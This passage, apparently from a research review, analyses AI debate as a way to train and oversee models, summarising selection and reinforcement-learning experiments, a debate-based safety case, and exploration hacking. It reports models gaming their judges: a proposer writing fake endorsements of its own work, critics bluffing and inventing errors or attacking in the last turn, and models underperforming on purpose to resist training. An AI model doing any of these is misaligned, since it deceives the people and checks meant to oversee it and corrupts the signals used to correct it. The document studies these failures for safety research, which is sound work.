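Selection starts at the ends of the tree, where, for each critique, it favours the rebuttals that raise the proposer's score most. For each solution, it then favours the critiques that leave the lowest score, and finally it favours the solutions that score highest against those critiques.

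The researchers could vary the pressure at each level without generating more text. Suppose there are N outputs, ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best. If we draw n of them at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best, the output ranked k wins with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The probability that the output ranked k wins is the chance that every draw ranks k or lower, minus the chance that every draw ranks below k. With 50 outputs and n = 10 draws, the top output wins 18% of the time.

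### Two solutions with two critiques each

Suppose solution A is correct and solution B is wrong but better presented. The table gives invented scores. With two critiques and m = 2 draws, the optimised critic uses the more damaging critique three quarters of the time.

| Solution | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Unoptimised critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
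| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Without selection, the proposer gives the correct solution, A, half the time. If the judge sees only the solutions, best-of-2 selection favours the incorrect solution, B, and proposer accuracy falls to 25%. Adding the unoptimised critic makes A score higher than B, which raises accuracy to 75%. Optimising the critic lowers B's score further, but accuracy stays at 75% because A already scored higher.

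Optimising the critic would change the winner if critique 2 were less damaging and left B at 0.45. B would then beat A by 0.575 to 0.55 against the unoptimised critic, but lose by about 0.51 to about 0.53 against the optimised one. An optimised critic could also do harm if it found a convincing but false objection to A.

### Adding a critic and optimising it

The main experiments used 28 questions, made up of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, and mathematical theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, so that selection had room to improve the results.

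The instructions forbade the critic from conceding, so it objected to every correct solution. In the toy model from the background section, this means s was 1.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a clear sign of judge exploitation.

On LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs, adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate but raised its accuracy. The critic attacked every solution, so the judge could learn nothing from the mere presence of an objection. The content of the objections must have made the judge doubt wrong solutions more than correct ones.

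Optimising the critic made no detectable difference to average accuracy, but it helped on five of the ten programming questions. On those five, the stronger critiques gave an input on which the program failed. Optimisation hurt accuracy on one question for which even the strongest critiques gave no such input.

One of the helpful critiques contained an error. The program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. A weak critique tested this case, wrongly confirmed the program's answer of 6, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the score fell to zero.

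Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The critique identified an input on which the program fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. Selection favored a definite counterexample, and the judge, which had to answer in one word, evidently did not check the arithmetic. A critic trained on such verdicts might learn to state false counterexamples just as confidently.

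The "unoptimised critic" was also stronger than a single critique, because each solution's score was an average over all its critiques. According to a follow-up comment on the post, this averaging had a large effect, while searching for the most damaging critique added very little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A trainer who samples only one critique per solution would therefore have a noisier reward than the tree's averaged scores.

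The experiment doesn't establish that optimising the critic is useless. Stronger selection puts most of the weight on a few outputs, which makes the estimates noisier and small improvements harder to detect. To save money, the researchers gave the debaters no private reasoning, so critics often announced several flaws and then withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. The researchers also suggest that an optimised critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit an unoptimised one.

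### Rebuttals, extra thinking and deeper trees

A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy while raising the proposer's win rate. As with critiques, selecting the most persuasive rebuttals made no clear difference. The overall pattern also held on another 30 questions that the researchers picked at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time.

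Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals neither helped nor harmed the judge's verdicts. The critic's instructions may explain the difference. A critic that is free to agree usually doesn't object to correct solutions, so they need little defence. When the critic must attack every solution, a rebuttal can keep the judge from rejecting a correct one by showing that the objection is false.

The Lean result may be due to limits on what the judge could check. A rebuttal can trace a program's code on a particular input or point to particular cells in a puzzle. But whether a step in a Lean proof works can depend on details of the Lean software and its library, which the judge could not run. The proposer also had the last word, so a confident false defence went unanswered.

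Debates with more turns also contain more text, so the gains might have come from extra computation. To test this, Arcadia Alignment gave proposers without an opponent a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. On LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before its verdict also helped when there was no critic, but made little difference to the debate results.

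A single failing input or wrong cell could again settle many of the disputes. Testing longer arguments this way would be very expensive, because every extra turn multiplies the size of the tree. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques and 20 rebuttals, each question required about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500. If the critic gave 20 replies to every rebuttal, that would add a million calls, which would cost nearly $10,000 at the same price per call. Even with two options at each turn, a debate of 20 turns has over a million possible endings.

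### Learning across questions

Selecting a persuasive solution to one problem doesn't change how the model responds to the next, whereas training can make the model use a successful tactic routinely.

Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge accept any answer. A pool of 50 solutions includes such an output on only about 5% of questions, so selection would rarely exploit the phrase. Reinforcement learning could reward the phrase a few times, making it more common until the model eventually produces it on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selection may miss universal exploits like this.

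Selection can miss useful learning for the same reason. A critic that seldom calculates a correct counterexample might learn to do so reliably after many rewards, but selection can only choose among the attempts the critic already makes. Arcadia Alignment regards success under selection as necessary, though not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work. "Necessary" seems too strong, because a protocol could fail with a model's current critiques and succeed once the model has learned to write better ones.

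## Reinforcement learning on debates

Three studies from 2026 went beyond selection and trained debaters by reinforcement learning. In two of them, proposers became better at mathematics while critics learned to mislead the judge. In the third, models trained on prover-estimator debate learned almost nothing.

### A proposer with no opponent

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, first trained a proposer without a critic. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF. The proposer was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge got about 66% of the problems right when it solved them itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

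The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the ground truth. The proposer had learned to add remarks, written as if by the judge or a critic, that approved its own solution. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

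In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. The count then depends only on which of the first seven letters are left, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704.

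After this solution, the proposer added several paragraphs of imagined reviews, in which the critic could find no flaws and the judge found the argument easy to follow. Its prompt had told it to expect a critic, but this training did not include one. The actual judge followed the same argument, made the same mistake and accepted the answer.

### What the critic added

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same starting model as both proposer and critic. For comparison, they trained a proposer directly on the correct answers. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

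| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Ground truth | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Replacing the judge with the ground truth raised peak accuracy by 4.67 percentage points. Adding a critic instead, without providing the correct answers, raised it by 2.11 points, 45% as much.

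The 45% is imprecise because it is one small difference divided by another. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true share between about 20% and 75%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high. They treat several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. If the answers carried only a quarter of the information they assume, the probability would be about 93%.

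The critic helped more after accuracy peaked than at the peak itself. As training continued, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off with one. Finding the peak requires the correct answers, so a trainer who lacks them can't know when to stop. Comparing peak accuracies therefore makes training without a critic look better than it would be for such a trainer.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer in debate. Carro and colleagues found that debates between untrained models seldom made weaker AI judges more accurate, and they doubt that fully automated training would be reliable. The two results are compatible because the critic helped during training by slowing the judge's decline as the proposer learned, and experiments with fixed debaters can't measure that effect.

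Slower learning might explain some of the difference. To keep training with two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly may take longer to find ways to exploit the judge. A proposer trained alone at the same reduced rate would be the cleanest control, but the three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds.

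Another test makes it less likely that accuracy held up only because the debaters learned slowly. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Later proposers won more often against the same critic until training was about 40% complete, and later critics became harder to beat until about 25%. Neither side clearly improved after that, so the debaters had had time to learn.

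These matches also showed no sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and lying then returns. But the opponents were never more than 5% of the training run apart, so the matches could have missed a slower cycle.

### Remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler remedies without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the comparison made training towards the judge's preferences more efficient. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

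Training on preliminary debates that allowed draws, or that used a critic with fixed parameters, did no better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's earlier selection experiments, however, optimising the critic made no detectable difference on average. The results may differ because a fixed critic is good enough until the proposer learns to get past it, and selection among a fixed set of solutions gives the proposer little chance to do so.

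When trained on a fifth of the problems with ground-truth rewards, the model did well on those problems and much worse on new ones. With the judge's rewards, the difference was smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a flaw in the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. A few exploitable problems in a training set could therefore teach the model a tactic that it uses everywhere.

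### A weaker judge and one more turn

Kenton and colleagues expected extra turns to matter more when the judge couldn't solve the problems itself. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. They compared a solution alone, with a critique, and with both a critique and a rebuttal.

The weakened judge stayed reliable longest when it saw the rebuttal and declined fastest when it saw only the solution. Proposer accuracy was also highest with the rebuttal and lowest with only the solution. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals brought no advantage with the standard judge.

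Reliability started lower in the weakened judge's debates with rebuttals than in the standard judge's debates without rebuttals, but it fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This fits the algebra of the reward gap, since a small positive gap only slows learning, while a gap that keeps shrinking eventually leaves nothing to learn from.

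The rebuttals helped even though the debaters' conduct was poor. The critic mostly bluffed, and its valid objections were nearly always about something the proposer had copied wrongly. The proposer's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. A possible reason is that many of the bluffs were easy to expose. If the critic has invented a quotation, the proposer can say so and the judge can look for it in the solution. In the toy model from the background section, such a reply lowers g, the judge's chance of believing an invented flaw, more than it lowers h, its chance of believing a real one.

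### Debaters told to mislead

In another set of runs, the proposer had instructions to solve each problem privately and then plant one subtle error, such as a wrong sign, that would change the final answer. At first the proposer complied, but often clumsily. It jumped to answers that its own working didn't support, and sometimes revealed the instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

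Training overrode the instruction: with or without a critic, the proposers reached a peak accuracy close to that of proposers with the ordinary prompt, and their later solutions looked the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem properly was the easier way to win. Debate again kept the judge more reliable than training without a critic did. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, then began to exploit the judge.

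The result was different for the misleading critic, which was prompted to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. Because the critic's reward is 1 − r, defending a wrong solution lowers its reward, but a successful attack on a correct solution is rewarded as much as any other successful attack. Training therefore gave the critic no incentive to stop attacking correct solutions. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept accepting them. Proposer accuracy still peaked at roughly the same level as with an ordinary critic, although the judge was less reliable.

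These runs provide evidence about debater truthfulness, in the sense of intent, only where the judge can usually recognise a wrong answer. In those cases a sabotaged solution loses more often than an honest one, so the reward discourages sabotage. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the reward would not discourage the proposer from following its instructions to sabotage. A proposer that misled only on such questions would also lose little reward.

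### A critic that knows more than it can convey

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on solutions from a fixed proposer and used the correct answers to determine the rewards. One critic labelled each solution correct or incorrect and earned a reward when its label was right. Another earned a reward when the judge reached the right verdict after reading what it wrote.

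The first critic learned to label new solutions reasonably well, while the second improved slowly. Their tasks differed, so their rewards aren't directly comparable, but the model evidently learned to recognise correct solutions more easily than to persuade the judge that they were correct. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial judgement too rarely.

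According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps when it judges better than the judge and the judge checks its claims. Results from the labelling critic suggest that training can meet the first requirement, while those from the persuading critic suggest that the second may be harder to meet. Barnes and Christiano had seen something similar in the physics debates, where experts could be confident of an answer but unable to make a layperson equally confident.

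The scoring rule made persuasion harder because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. Once the critic has exposed a real flaw, the judge can no longer rely on the proposer's reasoning and may have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

The second critic also had to argue for correct solutions, which a critic in ordinary debate training never has to do, so its slow progress doesn't show that debate training fails. The result does suggest that there may be a limit to how much the critiques can improve, even when the critic knows the answer.

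### A better proposer and a less accurate judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had a similar design but found that the judge's accuracy fell sharply. Wells and colleagues trained debaters from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and other runs used the same Qwen model that the debaters started from.

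The study compared four kinds of training: ground-truth rewards, open consultancy, debates with one critique, and longer debates in which the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems. A run of 100 steps with the longer debates cost about $250.

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced final accuracy between that of consultancy and that of ground-truth rewards. With the Qwen judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could label almost every solution correctly at the start.

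In the longer debates with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by claiming that it fell short of a complete proof. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more gradually.

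The reward gap explains how the proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. The figures in this table are invented, on the assumption that 90% of solutions are correct.

| Stage of training | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Reward gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 88% |
| Late | 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 45.5% |

By the late stage, the judge is wrong more often than right. But a correct solution still earns 0.40 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so each update favours correct solutions, though less strongly than before.

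A proposer's tricks damage this signal more than a critic's do. Suppose the judge gives a plain, correct solution 0.8 and a wrong one 0.4. If the proposer adds a fake endorsement that raises the wrong solution's score to 0.95, the update reinforces both the mistake and the trick. If a bullying critic halves both scores, the correct solution still leads by 0.4 to 0.2. The critic's tricks give the proposer no new way to win, so the proposer's best strategy is still to give a correct solution.

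This supports a narrower aim for debate training. Since only the proposer's answers matter after training, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie as long as the proposer becomes more accurate. They compare an ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Wells and colleagues also find this position defensible, although they consider the critic's exploitation of the judge perhaps their most important result.

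The position seems reasonable as long as the reward gap stays clearly positive. The risk is that the proposer and critic share parameters, so training rewards the same model for correct answers as proposer and for fabrication as critic. Kenton and colleagues note that the roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate models would need twice the memory. Neither study tested whether a model trained to bluff as a critic becomes less honest in other settings.

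### Judge strength, difficulty and room to argue

Several differences between the two studies could explain why one judge held up better than the other.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Much left for the model to learn | Mostly within the model's ability |
| Judge | Slightly better than the proposer at the start | Weaker than the proposer, or the same model |
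| Private reasoning | No fixed limit for the critic | At most 768 tokens |
| Critique | At most 50, 100 or 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or roughly 570 words |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer in debates with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge over training | Stayed reliable much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

In both studies, the stronger judge failed more slowly than the weaker one. The Qwen judge lasted longer than the Llama judge, and the standard Gemini judge lasted longer than the weakened one. A stronger judge therefore delays failure, but in Wells and colleagues' runs it didn't stop the critic from learning to make spurious attacks. Kenton and colleagues tested a modest difference in ability between judge and debaters. Their judge solved about 66% of the problems and their best debate-trained proposers about 75%, so their results provide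 little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the debaters.

Task difficulty affects what the critic practises. If 75% of solutions are correct, a quarter of those the critic attacks are wrong, but if 95% are correct, only one in twenty is. Training on easy problems should therefore teach the critic more about bluffing against correct solutions than about finding flaws. This effect grows as the proposer improves, because more of its solutions are correct.

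Kenton and colleagues believe that the MATH problems were so easy for the Qwen model that Wells and colleagues had to restrict its private reasoning to make them harder. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to reason within that limit rather than learning more mathematics. The restriction may also have affected the critic, which had little space to look for a real error but ample space to write indignant arguments. In the DeepMind experiments, the critic could reason privately at any length but had to keep its arguments to the judge short.

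The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Wells and colleagues published one run of each kind, and they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also didn't try a critic with fixed parameters, so their runs can't show whether training the critic contributed to the proposer's gains. They present the work as an early sign that debate training can work.

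### Why a word limit protected the judge

Kenton and colleagues found that without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Proposer accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. They now think that players in debate training will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

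A hypothetical example shows how a limit can make the reward signal usable. Suppose the critic attacks every solution and finds the flaw in every wrong one, so that the reward gap is h − g. Without a limit, the judge might believe 98% of real flaws (h) and 95% of invented ones (g). Correct solutions would then earn 0.05 on average and wrong ones 0.02. With eight verdicts per solution, a correct solution's score would vary by about 0.08 through chance, which is more than the gap of 0.03. If a limit lowered the two rates to 90% and 30%, correct solutions would earn 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, and the chance variation of about 0.16 would be much smaller than the gap of 0.6.

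A length limit works in this way only if it weakens invented objections more than real ones. That seems likely in contest mathematics, where a critic can often state a decisive error in a sentence or two. In one published debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It found the smallest value that one condition allowed for a certain sum, and assumed that three positive numbers could produce it. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that at this value the relevant cubic equation has one real root instead of three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution. The proposer's minimum was about 15.86 and the true one is about 15.97, so a rough numerical check might have missed the error.

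An invented objection has no such decisive fact to support it, and more words let the critic add accusations that the judge has to deal with. In another published debate, the critic's short critique made only one accusation, that a correct solution about a geometric sequence had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge checked the case, found that the proposer had handled it properly and accepted the solution.

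Debaters still bluffed under the word limit. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate, though proposer accuracy remained stable. The limit also didn't make the critic honest, since even critics with tight limits learned to attack correct solutions.

### What the limit costs

Some flaws take longer to explain. A proof may omit a case that looks harmless until several steps later, or two sections of a plan may rely on assumptions that conflict only in unusual conditions. A critic with 150 words can state that the flaw exists but may not have room to show the judge how to check it. The judge then has no more reason to believe this objection than an invented one.

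Continuing the example, suppose the judge believes a real flaw 90% of the time if its explanation fits within the limit. If the explanation doesn't fit, the judge believes the flaw only 30% of the time, the same rate as for a bluff. The reward gap is then 0.54 when 90% of wrong solutions have flaws whose explanations fit, 0.30 when half do, and 0.06 when only 10% do.

Training could also change these shares. Wrong solutions whose flaws can be explained within the limit earn 0.1, so they become rarer. Wrong solutions whose flaws can't be explained within it earn 0.7, the same as correct ones, so training doesn't discourage them. As training removes the mistakes that are easy to explain, a growing share of those that remain will be hard to explain, even if the proposer doesn't intend this.

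No such drawback was visible in the DeepMind runs. Training progressed similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reached similar peak accuracy, which suggests that most of the important flaws could be explained briefly. But training with debate fell 2.6 points short of training with ground-truth rewards, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Flaws that take more than 150 words to explain may account for part of the gap.

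### Few words, long arguments

The limit applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the proposer's solution, so it didn't restrict how long an argument could be. The critic also doesn't need many words to dispute a long argument if the debate has enough rounds. In the 1,024-step dispute from the section on ideal debaters, the critic only has to say "first half" or "second half" ten times, which takes twenty words. A limit of 150 words per turn wouldn't prevent this.

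The DeepMind debates had at most one critique, so the critic had to make its whole case at once instead of narrowing the dispute over several rounds. In that format, a word limit restricts which flaws the critic can expose. Wells and colleagues gave the critic a second turn, but the critic used it for a surprise attack. Both studies used contest problems with fairly short solutions. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about argument length, even though they varied the number of turns and words.

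A better remedy might be to stop rewarding invented objections, rather than only shortening them. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names a specific test that it predicts a model's output will fail, and an external validator checks whether it does. The critic receives a reward only if the validator confirms the failure. In the toy model, this sets g to zero, so the reward gap depends only on how often the critic finds a real flaw. But this method needs a validator that can settle each objection, such as a program that runs a test case, and debate is meant for tasks that often have no such validator.

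Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or each would only expose another weakness.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou trained models on the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, in which the prover divides a claim into subclaims and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. They used questions from QuALITY, whose passages are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

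The prover and estimator were separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with a billion parameters. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, which decided whether subclaims were true. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round. After every round, the researchers updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's labels. They updated the prover after every fifth round, using group relative policy optimisation.

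The estimator's score was the squared difference between its probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score fluctuated throughout training without steady improvement, and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the original model remained almost flat, which means its behaviour had hardly changed.

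Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

Guan and Hou conclude that a strategy may be an equilibrium in theory even if models can't learn it through small, gradual updates. They regard the failure as structural, not merely a result of using small models. That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support.

The prover received one update every five rounds, or at most 20 in 100 rounds, and the training method penalised it for moving away from the original model. A flat KL divergence is unsurprising under these conditions. The prover hardly changed, so it can't be said to have converged to anything, although Guan and Hou write that the agents converged to degenerate strategies.

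The rewards also differed from those in the theory. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and a person judges only the claim that remains at the end. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the oracle's labels for the subclaims and based the prover's reward on the oracle's labels too. Nobody would have such labels for the questions the protocol is meant to handle. The estimator had more help than the theory allows and still didn't learn. The result shows that the model was poor at estimating whether statements about a long text were true, but it doesn't test whether the model would have learned to do so under the protocol's own rewards.

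The labels were unreliable, and Guan and Hou report that the resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Many subclaims had little connection to the claim they were supposed to support, so even an accurate label for a subclaim gave little information about whether the original answer was correct.

Finally, the theory's completeness guarantee applies only to a prover that can answer the subclaims and divide a claim in a stable way. This prover could do neither and, as expected, earned little. The experiment therefore shows that a precondition of the theorem was missing, but it provides almost no evidence against the theorem.

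The long passages in QuALITY did not lead to long arguments, since a sentence or two may settle a question. To test long arguments, Guan and Hou would have needed deeper trees and models able to build them. They propose starting with more reliable labels and a set of coherent subclaims, then training the estimator alone, and finally training both roles together and looking for obfuscation.

Their general point may still be right. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier theory mostly analysed the game between the debaters and ignored that debate is a way of training them. They treat training as a learning problem and prove that adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a judge. They therefore define a cooperative version of debate and work out which problems a model can learn through it. They also consider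 judges who sometimes give the wrong verdict.

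## Safety arguments and debaters that hold back in training

Even if debate rewards better answers, a company that wants to use a debate-trained model also needs to argue that the model won't cause serious harm where it is deployed. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outline one for such a model. They call it a sketch because it relies on research that nobody has done yet.

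### Four claims

The imagined model does AI research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues focus mainly on the risk of sabotage, such as faked data or a false conclusion that other researchers rely on.

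| Claim | What it rests on | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium | A proof that efficient debaters can reach one; rewards that have levelled off; evidence that the debaters have tried the strategies that pay best | Debaters may avoid some strategies |
| Close to equilibrium, the model is rarely wrong | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every branch of the argument; evidence that such an examination finds the truth | Judges may share biases, and arguments may be unstable |
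| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debates about the model's work, and regular retraining | Retraining may come too late |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take; isolation between runs | The model may coordinate its errors |

The second claim has to be argued indirectly because nobody can compare the model's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation, far too large to run, in which a judge rules on every branch of the tree of arguments. They hope to show that this computation would give true answers and that debate gives nearly the same ones. The theorem on prover-estimator debate, published a month later, partly establishes the second point for stable arguments.

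The full computation could also go wrong, because an expert's intuition may have no step-by-step defence, or because a proposer could define a term differently in different branches. Cross-examination guards against inconsistent definitions, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

For the third claim, the company would keep holding debates about the model's actions and retraining it on the results. It would also train a version of the model to check each finished paper, and would use the paper only if it passed several debates in a row. Suppose a false paper passes one debate with probability 20%. If errors in different debates are independent, it passes five with probability 0.03%. But if the 20% are papers that exploit a permanent blind spot in the judge, the same papers pass every debate, and the probability of passing five is still 20%.

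### Arguments that a debater never makes

In the safety case, as in the original debate proposal, training is supposed to produce truthfulness because, according to the second claim, the best strategies are truthful. But the first claim requires the debaters to try those strategies. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model produces. If a critic never mentions a certain kind of flaw, training can't reward it for doing so, however well the judge would have responded.

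Suppose training samples 80,000 critiques on the relevant questions. An objection that the critic makes once in 1,000 attempts will come up about 80 times, so the algorithm can reinforce it. An objection that it makes once in ten million attempts has less than a 1% chance of coming up at all.

A critic that rarely makes an objection may be unable to find the flaw. In exploration hacking, it could make the objection but avoids doing so to influence the outcome of training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions: the model can produce the behaviour that developers want, but on some training questions it almost never does. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes the same problem as an AI intentionally giving very low probability to actions that would score well.

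In the toy model from the background section, a critic that holds back lowers d, its chance of raising a real flaw. Obfuscated arguments also lower d, so researchers can't tell from the rewards alone whether a critic is unable to find the flaw or is holding back.

Debate offers some protection against holding back, because a critic that stays silent about a real flaw loses reward to the proposer. But the two debaters are often copies of one model. If both avoid the same subject, neither can learn from the other's arguments that raising it would have earned more reward.

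### Checking whether debaters hold back

Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. The researchers don't know how to obtain robust guarantees and expect to need new methods for looking inside models.

One of their more concrete ideas is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, they would take this as evidence that the proposer had not been holding back. But the reward would also stay high if the critic were holding back, and further training may not change that. A critic built from a different model would make the test more convincing.

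Developers could also take many samples from a model they trust and keep the best. The best sample's score sets a minimum that the debater should reach with more training. This would expose a debater that falls short of the trusted model, but not one that hides abilities the trusted model lacks. Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

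### Experiments on holding back

Jang and colleagues tested whether models could resist reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on selected tasks, then rewarded them for doing well. Some of the models resisted, and their scores on the selected tasks stayed flat or fell while they continued to perform well or improve on other tasks. This shows that models can resist training, but the researchers had taught these models to underperform, so it doesn't show that models would start doing so by themselves.

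The resistance was fairly easy to detect. Another language model, reading only the final outputs, could reliably distinguish these models from less capable ones that were doing their best. Small random changes to the parameters temporarily improved scores on a suppressed task, which suggests the models still had the ability. Fine-tuning on examples of good work restored one ability in 10 steps and another in about 100.

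These methods may work less well in debate training. The models reasoned openly about underperforming, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that stealthier models could be harder to catch. Fine-tuning also requires examples of good work. For one task, the examples came from a smaller model, but the researchers could still select the good ones, which is much harder when nobody can check the answers.

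Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that they had not fine-tuned. In one test, 12 models could find files describing their supposed training and why a high score might be bad for them. Another language model classified the responses and identified exploration hacking in 23.3% of trials when the files gave the most information and in 17.9% when they gave the least. With 20 trials per model in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

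When the information came in the prompt instead, exploration hacking was rare unless the prompt gave the models a lot of help. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about holding back but don't naturally tend to do it. The prompt experiments support this conclusion better than the 17.9% figure does. Neither experiment trained the models on their answers, so they don't show whether the behaviour would survive training.

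### Holding back in debate

Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied the problem in debate training. In their first experiment, the critic began with a tendency to accept false answers about health, even on questions it could answer correctly. Rejecting a false answer always earned a reward of 1, while accepting one earned 1 − c on average, where c was the probability that the judge penalised the mistake. When c was 0.1, rejecting a false answer therefore earned only 0.1 more on average than accepting it.

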